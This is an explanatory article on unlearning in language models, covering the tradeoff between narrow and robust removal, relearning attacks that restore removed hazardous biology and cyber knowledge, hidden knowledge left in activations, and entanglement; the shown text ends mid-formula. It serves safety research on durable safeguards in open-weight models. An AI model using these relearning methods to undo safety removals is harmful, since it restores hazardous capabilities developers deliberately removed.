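# The tradeoff between selectivity and robustness in removing knowledge from language models

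## What counts as narrow removal, and what counts as robust removal?

Unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses specified knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. The models here are large language models, neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network's weights, which are billions of numbers. A model's knowledge of virology or French grammar is spread across those weights, and nobody has an index of where each piece of knowledge is stored.

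Interest in removing knowledge from language models grew out of privacy law. European and Californian rules let people demand the deletion of data about them, and retraining a large model from scratch after every request would cost far too much. Copyright holders have similar complaints. Much recent work instead tries to remove knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

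Developers want a removal to be selective, changing as little as possible other than its target, and robust, surviving attempts to bring the knowledge back. Methods that do well on selectivity have tended to do badly on robustness, and vice versa. Researchers disagree about whether this tradeoff is unavoidable or a flaw in the methods.

### Saying what should go and what should stay

A developer specifies what to remove with two sets of examples. The forget set holds examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples of what it should keep. In privacy work, the forget set is part of the training data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, invented 200 authors, taught a model twenty questions and answers about each, and then tried to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of those authors. For hazardous knowledge, both sets are only samples, because nobody can list every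 training document that contributed to it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built their biology forget set from research papers and used Wikipedia text as their retain set. They scored the result on WMDP, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that serves as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge.

Selectivity is hardest to achieve for legitimate knowledge close in subject to the target, such as general virology beside weapons-relevant virology. Average scores can hide damage to this neighbouring knowledge. Li and colleagues cut one model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where random guessing would score 25. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam across many academic subjects, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0, but its scores on the virology and computer security parts of MMLU fell steeply. Maini and colleagues also found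 more damage closer to the target when they removed knowledge about 5 per cent of their invented authors. Answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors less so, and answers about the wider world hardly at all.

Calling a removal "narrow" means little without knowing what the researchers tested. Many experiments fix a disruption budget, the largest change in general behaviour that they allow a removal to cause. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) stop every method once the model's predictions on 128 Wikipedia passages have drifted from the original model's by more than 0.01 in KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. This limit makes the comparison between methods fair, but it is a weak guarantee that the model's harmless knowledge of virology is intact.

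### Why removal has to last

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it rolled back an update of GPT-4o. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can switch off external filters, retrain the weights and pass on copies, which the developer cannot reliably recall. These risks become more serious as models become more capable. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological-risk knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Developers planning an open release therefore have to consider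 every version that somebody might make from the file, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) puts this at the centre of risk analysis before release.

Removing knowledge from the weights is attractive in this setting because anyone who gets the file also gets the safeguard. But the safeguard is useful only if users cannot easily reverse it. Researchers test this with a relearning attack, in which they train the unlearned model further to recover the removed knowledge. The post-attack score measures how well the model then answers questions about that knowledge.

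The choice of training data for the attack matters because retraining could teach the model the answers being tested. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, follow a design in which they unlearn a collection of facts, retrain the model on 80 per cent of them, and test it only on the other 20 per cent. If the two groups of facts are independent, the retraining cannot have taught the model the test answers, so any that return must have stayed in the weights.

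No removal survives unlimited retraining, since a user with the right data can teach a model anything it is able to learn. Robustness is therefore a matter of how much effort an attacker needs to restore the knowledge, and it can take little. Casper and colleagues report that attackers have repeatedly undone leading methods within dozens of training steps. They add that even a method that resists thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to undo.

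The usual standard for complete removal is the oracle model, which is trained from the start without the unwanted material. An attacker can still teach the oracle the missing subject, but has to do so from scratch. If an unlearned model takes as long to relearn the subject as the oracle takes to learn it, the attacker has no head start.

A model can answer like the oracle without its knowledge having been robustly removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate an oracle's outputs almost perfectly, but it still relearned the forgotten material much faster than the oracle did. For this reason, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three outcomes: behavioural suppression, where the model merely stops producing the knowledge; a weakening of the knowledge's internal traces; and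 true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one that never had the forget set. They conclude that no method in their survey achieves true forgetting. A removal could fall short of this demanding standard and still be hard to reverse.

Researchers compare methods on selectivity and robustness using a Pareto frontier, the set of results where improving one means worsening the other. Suppose one method preserves 95 per cent of a model's virology score but lets half the removed knowledge return under attack, while another preserves 80 per cent and lets a tenth return. Neither is better on both measures, so both may lie on the frontier. A method that preserves 80 per cent and lets half return is not on the frontier, because each of the other two is better on one measure and equal on the other.

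Published frontiers plot different quantities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, plot forgetting against preserved performance, both measured before anyone attacks the model. Lee and colleagues plot preserved performance against resistance to relearning, and only a plot of that kind bears on the tradeoff between selectivity and robustness. Both kinds of frontier reflect only the methods people have tried, so a better method can move them.

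### How the common methods work

Most unlearning methods train the model to minimize a loss with one term for the forget set and one for the retain set.

Gradient difference, or GradDiff, trains in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

Each $L$ on the right is the model's average prediction error on that set, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. The forget term has no lower bound, because that probability can keep shrinking towards zero. Zhang and colleagues found that this reversed training, with or without a retain term, could quickly wreck the model, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

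Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), works with a ratio $r$, the current model's probability for a forget-set answer divided by the original model's. The ratio starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. With $\beta$ a constant that the developer chooses, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\log(1+r^{\beta})$$

This loss cannot fall below zero, and the weight on each example's gradient shrinks as the model forgets it. At $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value keeps 77 per cent of its initial weight, and one at a ten-billionth keeps 18 per cent. Researchers usually add the same retain term as in GradDiff.

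Both of those losses depend only on the model's outputs, whereas representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on its internal representations. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the token's internal representation is its activation, a list of thousands of numbers that encodes what the network has computed about the token in its context. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where texts that the network treats alike lie close together.

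RMU takes the activation $h$ at one chosen layer and drives it towards a meaningless target on forget-set text, while holding it in place on retain-set text:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h_\theta - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h_\theta - h_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ is the current model's activation, $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets how far to push. The form follows *Beyond Forgetting* (2026). An early version by Li and colleagues, called CUT, used a more meaningful direction, namely the difference between the activations for a prompt telling the model it was a novice in a subject and one telling it that it was an expert.

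### What an edit does inside one layer

Whichever loss a developer picks, the change reaches the weights by the same route, and its form explains why neighbouring knowledge is at risk at all. Take one layer with a weight matrix $W$. For a given token it receives an input activation $a$ and produces the output $Wa$. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, works out how the loss would respond to a small change in that output. This response is the output gradient $g$. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies input number $j$ and feeds output number $i$, so a small change in that weight alters the loss in proportion to $g_i a_j$. Doing this for every weight, and adding up over the tokens $t$ in the forget set, gives the update for a simple training step of size $\eta$:

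$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_t g_t\, a_t^{\top}$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix built from two lists of numbers. The rank of an update, the number of independent directions in which it can act, therefore cannot exceed the number of tokens, so a handful of tokens can produce only a very constrained update. Sondej and Yang note that most tokens contribute almost nothing.

Now feed the edited layer a different text, with input activation $a'$. Its output shifts by

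$$\Delta W a' = -\eta \sum_t (a_t \cdot a')\, g_t$$

The dot product $a_t \cdot a'$ is large when two activations point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. An edit aimed at one text therefore moves the layer's output on another in proportion to how much their activations overlap. More generally, entanglement is the degree to which removed and kept knowledge use the same internal structure. Overlap at one layer does not prove that the model's answers will get worse, since later layers may be unaffected by the shift or correct for it.

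Principal components describe where the overlap lies. If each activation had only two numbers, we could plot every token in a collection of texts as a point. If the points formed a long, thin cloud, the first principal component would be the direction along its length, in which the points vary most, and the second would be the direction across it, in which they vary little. In a real network, the same calculation subtracts the average activation, finds the direction of greatest variance, then finds the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to that one, and so on through thousands of dimensions. Directions with large variance are called dominant, and those with small variance are called minor.

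Suppose two texts have activations (10, 1) and (10, −1), with the long axis first. The long axis contributes 100 to their dot product and the short axis subtracts 1, giving 99. The first text's dot product with itself is 101. An edit computed from the first text therefore shifts the layer's output on the second 98 per cent as strongly, even though the two are on opposite sides of the long axis, because the short coordinate, the only one that differs, contributes so little to the dot product.

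Real activations do look lopsided in this way. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the first few components hold the great majority of the variance in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. When Sondej and colleagues translated the components of hazardous-biology text back into vocabulary, the dominant ones corresponded to broad words such as "virus" and "RNA" and to common words such as "the", while minor ones responded to much more specialised content. Whether a direction is dominant or minor depends on the texts, so one that is minor over a collection of biology papers may be dominant over legal contracts.

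### Three strengths of the tradeoff claim

"Selectivity and robustness trade off" can mean at least three things, and evidence for a modest version does not establish a bolder one.

The modest version of the claim is that current methods gain robustness only by giving up selectivity. In support, Casper and colleagues report that techniques which withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. A single existing method that is both robust and selective would refute the claim, and Sondej and colleagues say they have built one.

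A bolder version of the claim is that no change to a given trained network's weights, including changes nobody has yet thought of, can durably remove the knowledge while leaving neighbouring knowledge intact. Establishing this would take an argument about the network itself, such as a proof based on how far the two bodies of knowledge overlap inside it, and not just a long list of failed methods. The answer could also differ between two networks that behave alike but store their knowledge differently. Casper and colleagues leave the matter open, writing that "there also might be fundamental limitations" on what developers can remove after training.

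The strongest version of the claim is that no procedure can avoid the tradeoff, even one that filters the training data or keeps the hazardous material in a separate part of the network from the beginning. The natural test is the oracle model, which never saw the hazardous material, and the result may differ between subjects. If the oracle is good at general virology and slow to learn the dangerous part, the claim is false for that pair of subjects. The claim would be true for subjects where the legitimate knowledge is enough to work out the rest. Offensive and defensive computer security may be such a case, and Casper and colleagues list it among the open questions for data filtering.

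Each version also makes two claims, that robust removal does damage and that narrow removal is shallow. If they are read as rules without exceptions, with one fixed threshold for damage and one for recovery, the two claims are logically equivalent. But researchers usually mean them more loosely, as claims about tendencies and causes, and then one can be true without the other. Testing the first claim requires collecting removals that survive attack and checking neighbouring knowledge for damage, while testing the second requires collecting removals that disturb almost nothing else and attacking them. If every method in a study did noticeable damage, the study has no narrow removals to attack, and so provides no evidence about whether they would have held.

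A method can also be neither narrow nor robust. Xiao and colleagues found that, on the cyber questions in WMDP, RMU lowered general knowledge by about twelve points and then lost nearly all of its effect under a relearning attack. Some evidence also suggests that narrow removal need not be shallow. Sondej and Yang report that everything their runs removed before the loss on retained text rose by 0.1 per cent stayed removed under attack, while what they removed after that point usually came back.

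## Why does removed knowledge come back so easily?

Most of the narrow removals that researchers have attacked turned out to be shallow: the model stopped giving the answers, and a little further training brought them back. The test that made this hard to dispute, which Sondej and Yang later adopted, comes from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

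### Recovering facts by training on other facts

Deeb and Roger define real removal, as opposed to suppression, with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization began in 1948. Imagine that it had begun in 1949, and that a model had learned that date instead. If unlearning truly removes the date, the weights afterwards should look the same in both worlds, apart from the randomness of training. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the requirement is

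$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collected facts that a model could not work out from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They unlearned all five groups from the open model Llama 3 8B, retrained it on four, and tested it on the fifth. The unlearning used ordinary prose, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. They tried GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that lowered accuracy on retained questions by no more than 5 per cent. Their measure of success for the attacker was

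$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy on it after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge the model acquired in its original training, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent with every method. Because the original model gets the same retraining, any benefit from practising the question format cancels out. The rate slightly overstates the attacker's success, since a model that knew nothing would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly.

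If the facts are independent, the recovered answers must have stayed in the weights. Deeb and Roger checked independence for one set of facts, all invented birthdays. They trained a model that had never seen these birthdays on four groups of them, and it scored at most 31.2 per cent on the fifth group, not far above guessing.

It is less obvious why retraining on some facts should restore others. Unlearning may have taught the model something general, such as a tendency to answer this kind of question badly, so that retraining on four groups of facts undoes it for the fifth as well. If unlearning had destroyed each fact separately, retraining on four groups would not restore the fifth. Deeb and Roger also tried a harder case. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so they knew that the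 facts were still present. During unlearning they also trained the model to keep giving the other birthdays, so the suppression had to work name by name. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83.

The test is more reliable when it finds knowledge than when it finds none. A method that hid each fact in a different part of the network could pass, because exposing four groups of facts might leave the fifth hidden. Recovery also depends on when the model learned the facts. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays just before unlearning them in the usual way, GradDiff and training on wrong answers gave recovery rates below 35 per cent, close to what guessing would produce, though RMU's rate stayed high. They suspect that knowledge added late is superficial and easy to reverse. This is a reason for caution about any result on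 TOFU, because its facts about invented authors are also added late.

### What kind of text brings it back

An attacker may not have any of the forget set, so Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried retraining on text that was only related to it. In one experiment they unlearned Harry Potter material from Llama-2-7B, then retrained the model on part of that material, without any sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" and the retrained model answered "Hermione Granger". Such attacks recovered the name more than 70 per cent of the time after light unlearning, and less often after more extensive unlearning.

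Hu and colleagues' other experiment used the hazardous subjects in WMDP. They found public articles related to fifteen of its questions, had a language model write paragraphs of general background from them, and checked that these contained no direct answers to the test questions. They retrained the unlearned model on the paragraphs, then asked it 70 questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The open model Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1 (the lowest mark) after NPO, and 5.08 after retraining. This is weaker evidence than Deeb and Roger's, because general background might help a model work out an answer, and the grader rewarded relevant replies without checking them against an answer key. Still, such a large recovery from so little text is hard to explain as new learning.

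In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that a shared subject between the retraining text and the forgotten material explains much less of the recovery than a benchmark called BLUR had suggested. BLUR's datasets differed in size, so some gave the model more training steps than others, and it measured recovery at one fixed point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score from each run, most of the advantage of a shared subject disappeared. On the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

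They then tested the effects of subject and sentence structure separately, using TOFU's invented authors. They tried to recover the full names of some unlearned authors by retraining the model on one of two sets. The first asked other questions about the same people, such as where they were born. The second asked for full names in the same wording, but for different authors whom the model was supposed to remember. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent (GradDiff without the retain term), retraining on the first set restored none of the names, even though its questions and answers contained them. A few steps on the second set brought the names back.

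Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words the unlearning had affected. The answers begin with something like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning had made the model much worse at predicting those stock words than at predicting the name itself. Retraining on other answers with the same opening repaired the stock words, and the name followed. When they had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, the names stopped returning after 50 unlearning steps. An average of three scores on the retained authors also rose, from 0.16 to 0.31. Both averages are poor, but robustness and selectivity improved together, which would be surprising if improving one always worsened the other.

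It is unclear how far the explanation extends beyond TOFU, since few real documents are so formulaic. It also fits Deeb and Roger's result poorly, because they used prose for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, so the retraining did not simply restore the suppressed wording.

Experiments on language are difficult to interpret because a model can infer things it never read, and its score depends on the question's wording. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using small image classifiers, which also take little compute to retrain from scratch. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and then made it unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual ones because a network can recognise a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture. A network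 that had never seen the 500 pictures classified just under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods brought the trained network's accuracy on them down to about the same level.

Siddiqui and colleagues next trained these networks a little further on the retained pictures alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 100 in several of the unlearned networks, but did not change in the network that had never seen them. The effect was somewhat weaker with new pictures in place of the retained ones, which suggests that seeing the original training data again contributes to the recovery. The researchers link the recovery to how little the weights had moved from their original values, and propose methods that move them further. If language models behave similarly, a user could restore removed knowledge by accident while training a model for a harmless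 purpose.

### Copying a model that never had the knowledge

Perhaps these methods fail because they aim at the wrong outputs. GradDiff, for instance, makes the correct text less likely without specifying what the model should produce instead. Lee and colleagues tested the outputs of an oracle, which should be the ideal target.

To study the removal of Korean, Lee and colleagues trained two models of the same design, each with 100 million parameters. The reference model trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle on a billion tokens of English only. They then trained the reference model to match the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. They trained a third model from random weights to match the oracle in the same way. Finally, they trained the oracle and both copies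 on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and compared how quickly each model learned Korean at its fastest learning rate.

The oracle and the copy that began with random weights learned Korean slowly and at nearly the same pace. The copy that began as the reference model learned it much faster at every learning rate. The same happened in an arithmetic version, where the models were meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

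The copy that started from random weights and the copy that started from the reference model had the same teacher and ended with almost the same outputs, so neither the copying procedure nor the oracle's outputs can explain the difference between them. The difference must come from what was already in the reference model's weights. A better target for the outputs would therefore not, by itself, make unlearning robust. The removal in the matched reference model was shallow even though its outputs showed it to be highly selective, since the model handled English as the oracle did.

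These were very small models, and Korean made up half of the reference model's training, so the knowledge being removed was far broader than one hazardous area of biology. The result also doesn't show that every edit that matches an oracle's outputs must be easy to reverse. The copy that started from random weights relearned slowly, which is the basis for using distillation, the training of one model to imitate another, as a remedy.

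### What remains inside the model

Other researchers have looked for the surviving knowledge directly. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares each layer's activations for the same text before and after unlearning. The activations hardly changed in the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the later ones, so the unlearning acted mainly near the output.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan et al., 2026) includes a theorem that shows how an answer can disappear from a model's output but remain in its activations. In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation $R$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. If $W$ turns some direction $v$ in activation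 space into an equal change in every score, moving the activation along $v$ has no effect on the output, and any information that the network encodes along $v$ can't be detected from the output.

Let $S$ be the sensitive answer, $C$ the text so far and $Z$ the token that the model produces. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ for each possible answer, and $\tau^2$ the variance of the random noise along $v$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how far $v$ is from being perfectly invisible. Under the theorem's assumptions about the noise, which include that it follows a normal distribution,

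$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where $N(\mu_S)$, the entropy power, measures how widely the average positions spread out. If it is 15 times the noise variance, the activation carries at least two bits of information about the answer, taking logarithms to base 2. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output reveals nothing beyond what the text so far already reveals.

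This proves that suppression without erasure is possible, and experiments suggest that it is common. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder on part of the forget set to read answers from each layer, then tested it on the rest. After NPO, one Llama-2-7B model answered a question about a news story with 2004, but a decoder reading a layer shortly before the output produced the correct answer, 2005. The team found substantial leakage like this on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, a benchmark of news and books.

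A trained decoder may extract information that the network itself can no longer use. To test whether this leakage matters, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained models to defeat such decoders. A relearning attack on these models recovered 61 per cent less verbatim news text than it did with an earlier method designed to resist relearning. It recovered only 19 per cent less factual knowledge, so removing what the decoders could find evidently left a good deal behind.

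Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use the original model instead of a trained decoder to read the unlearned model's activations. They give both models the same question, copy the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original, and run the original's remaining layers. If the original still produces the right answer, the copied activations must have carried the knowledge. For comparison, they also copy activations from an oracle. In one example, copying from the oracle lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.30, while copying from the unlearned model lowered it by 0.30. The layer's score is the ratio, 0.23. A weighted average over layers gives an overall score from 0, if the knowledge is intact, to 1, if it is as absent as in the oracle.

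Their results on TOFU vary widely. One model that had learned to reply "I don't know" scored 0.08 overall, with 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and less than 0.05 on every other type. The best-balanced version of NPO scored 0.62 and that of RMU 0.67. AltPO, which trains the model towards plausible alternative answers, scored 0.82, above the 0.77 threshold that best separated models trained with the forget set from models trained without it. Some methods may have scored so high because the model had only 1 billion parameters and learned the forget set late in training, but the range of scores shows that there are possibilities other than suppression and erasure.

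A less direct approach compares the overall geometry of the activations. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that a single removal request left this geometry almost unchanged in every layer of the open model Yi-6B. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9 per cent after unlearning. With several methods, one pass of retraining brought it back to about 77 per cent. That retraining used the forget set, so some of the recovery could be new learning.

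The geometric measures can also mislead. One of them tracks only the first principal component and would miss an edit confined to minor directions. Another, centred kernel alignment, compares two whole sets of activations, but unlearning can rearrange activations without removing what they encode. Lee, Kim and Jo found it a poor detector of remaining knowledge. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.65 at distinguishing models trained with the forget set from models trained without it, while their patching method scored 0.97.

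### Is narrowness to blame?

Several of the same experiments produced removals that damaged other knowledge and were still easy to reverse. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on historical dates until accuracy on retained questions dropped to 25 per cent, and retraining still recovered most of the dates. Leaving out the retain term, which protects other knowledge, often made no difference either. The effort to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why these methods failed to remove the facts.

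Xu and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which retraining reversed an almost total collapse. After 100 successive removal requests carried out by gradient ascent, accuracy had fallen from 78.9 to 9.1 per cent on the forget set and from 65.5 to 6.2 per cent on retained material. Retraining restored accuracy to 80.0 and 65.0 per cent. With a learning rate six times higher, both figures fell to zero and retraining recovered only about 2 per cent.

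There are fewer examples of removals that were both narrow and lasting. Deeb and Roger's removal of birthdays is one, subject to the reservation about recently learned facts. Xu and colleagues report a case they call seemingly irreversible, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. It cut forget-set accuracy from 78.9 to 27.8 per cent, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5. But accuracy on retained material fell by 14 points, so the removal was not very narrow, and the retraining used none of the forget set. In their main experiments, which used other removal methods, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

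Most of the failures also come from a small family of methods that train a model to produce different outputs or scrambled activations and let gradient descent find the easiest way to do so. This may be why the removal is shallow. Yoon and colleagues attribute the shallowness to stock wording, and Xiao and colleagues attribute it to changes along dominant directions, which relearning reverses more easily than changes along minor ones. On either account, the problem is where the edit is made, and an equally small edit elsewhere might have lasted.

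## Does shared structure cause the damage to neighbouring knowledge?

The location of an edit also affects what else it damages. Entanglement is the usual explanation for harm to neighbouring knowledge, but until 2026 the evidence for it was mostly indirect. Researchers have since varied the entanglement of the network itself, and their results mostly support the explanation.

### From Paris to Madrid

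In one example, Sondej and Yang calculated the update that would make the open model Llama-3.2-1B less likely to finish "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and the update that would make it less likely to finish "The capital of Spain is" with "Madrid". The cosine similarity of the two updates, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, was 0.84. A small step that unlearns Paris therefore unlearns Madrid 84 per cent as strongly as a step of the same size aimed at Madrid.

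One layer's update for a single token is the outer product of an output gradient $g$ and an input activation $a$. If $g'$ and $a'$ are the corresponding quantities for the second sentence, the similarity of the two updates is

$$\cos(\Delta W,\Delta W') = \cos(g,g')\,\cos(a,a')$$

A value of 0.84 in one layer requires both the activations and the gradients to be very similar (0.95 and 0.88, for example). Most of the activity behind the two sentences is the same, because they have the same words in the same order, both concern a capital city, and both lead up to a name. An update can make "Paris" less likely by weakening the link between France and Paris, but also by disrupting how the model processes the word "capital" or by reducing its tendency to predict an answer after "is". The last two changes would also make "Madrid" less likely.

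The 84 per cent figure compares the directions of two updates. It does not measure how often the model gets Madrid wrong afterwards, and the damage could grow faster or slower over many steps.

Sondej and Yang's other comparisons suggest that the overlap depends heavily on wording. The Paris update was 54 per cent similar to the update for the same fact in German, but only 4 per cent similar to the one in Portuguese. For more distant facts, such as that diamond contains carbon, the similarity was around 8 per cent. The edit would therefore harm a different fact in the same words far more than the same fact in Portuguese, which is bad for selectivity and leaves the target partly in place.

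They also removed much of the overlap. They used a sentence about Rome to identify the rows and columns of a weight matrix that such sentences share, and left these out of the Paris update. The damage to Madrid fell from 33 to 5 per cent of the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. This observation led to their own editing method.

### Damage near and far

The earliest evidence for entanglement in language models was that removing knowledge did less damage to more distant subjects. When Maini and colleagues removed some of TOFU's invented authors, the model's knowledge of the other invented authors was damaged most and its general knowledge least. They took this ordering as a sign of "knowledge entanglement", but did not measure what the network shared between the groups. Closeness in subject was only one possible reason for the ordering, because questions about the forgotten and retained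 invented authors were also worded similarly, and the model had learned both groups in the same late round of training.

In *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, Chang and Lee (2025) tested the effect of wording by removing facts about ten famous people from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using four methods tuned to forget about the same amount. They then tested the model on people in the same professions, people linked to the targets on Wikipedia, and unrelated people. The questions about unrelated people had the same form as the forgotten ones ("When was Nelson Mandela born?"). Of the three groups, performance fell most on the unrelated people, and it fell by a smaller, roughly equal amount on the other two. It fell furthest on questions that matched the forgotten ones in both form and subject. The pattern held when Chang and Lee reworded the test questions, so the damage was not limited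 to one exact phrasing. Yoon and colleagues found that shared sentence form also reduces robustness, by helping forgotten answers return.

Removing a passage still damages knowledge of the same topic more than knowledge of other topics. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, built 100 forget sets from Wikipedia passages, ten for each of ten topics, and used three methods to remove each set separately from two open models. They measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. With gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity became 5.2 times as high on the forget set, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on passages about other topics. Average damage fell in that order for every combination of model and method. The differences looked smaller when they asked the same Llama models multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell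 by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics.

Other researchers have measured closeness by the model's own representations and found the same tendency. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), retained examples nearer to the forget set lost more. In *GONE* (2026), answer probability differed by 10 per cent between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones and the quarter least similar.

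Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, worked out why overlap should have this effect in a very simple model, linear regression, which multiplies each input $x$ by a list of weights to make a prediction. Suppose a developer removes one example, $x_f$, by gradient ascent. As in a single layer of a network, the prediction for a retained example $x_q$ shifts in proportion to the overlap $x_q \cdot x_f$, so squared error grows with the square of that overlap. Compared with a model retrained without $x_f$, the average extra error on $x_q$ is approximately

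$$c\,\sigma^2\,(x_q \cdot x_f)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data, and $c$ depends on $x_f$ and on the number and size of the steps but not on $x_q$. Doubling the overlap quadruples the harm. The pattern also appeared in a real image classifier: when they removed the handwritten digit 9, the digits whose representations were closest to 9 lost the most accuracy.

Training on a retain set may not fully repair this damage. Dolgova and Stich analysed a simplified classifier in which the developer gives the forgotten examples random labels and also trains on every retained example. In the limit, the classifier recovers completely on the retained examples, but it can still get new inputs wrong if they overlap with the forget set. This is a serious limitation for hazardous knowledge, where no retain set can contain everything worth keeping. The amount of damage also depends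 on the method, because overlap spreads whatever error the edit introduces. On a standard image dataset, replacing the random labels with predictions from a small model trained on nearby retained images brought the results much closer to those of retraining, especially near the forget set.

Some of this literature uses "entanglement" in another sense, and its results depend on the unlearning method. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) measured how strongly the people and things in a question were connected in the Harry Potter books or in Wikipedia articles about US senators. Before unlearning, models answered questions about well-connected things more often. This relationship weakened but persisted after the models were trained on generic replacement text. It reversed after gradient ascent with a retain term, which left well-connected facts the least likely to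 survive. Shah and colleagues suggest that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, so the method changes the same weights repeatedly. Their study concerns which forgotten facts leak out, not harm to neighbouring knowledge, but it gives reason to doubt that more entangled knowledge is always harder to remove.

### Varying the network

These correlations cannot show whether overlap inside the network causes the damage. Su and colleagues could predict much of the damage from the texts alone. For gradient ascent on Llama, their best predictor explained 82 per cent of the variation in damage across topics not used to train it. Similar texts probably produce overlapping activations, but they may also share words, facts and style, and any of these might explain the result.

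An early attempt to isolate entanglement used image classifiers. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, defined an entanglement score that divides the spread within the forget and retain sets by the separation between them:

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j\in F}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_F\rVert^2}{\frac12\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_F-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

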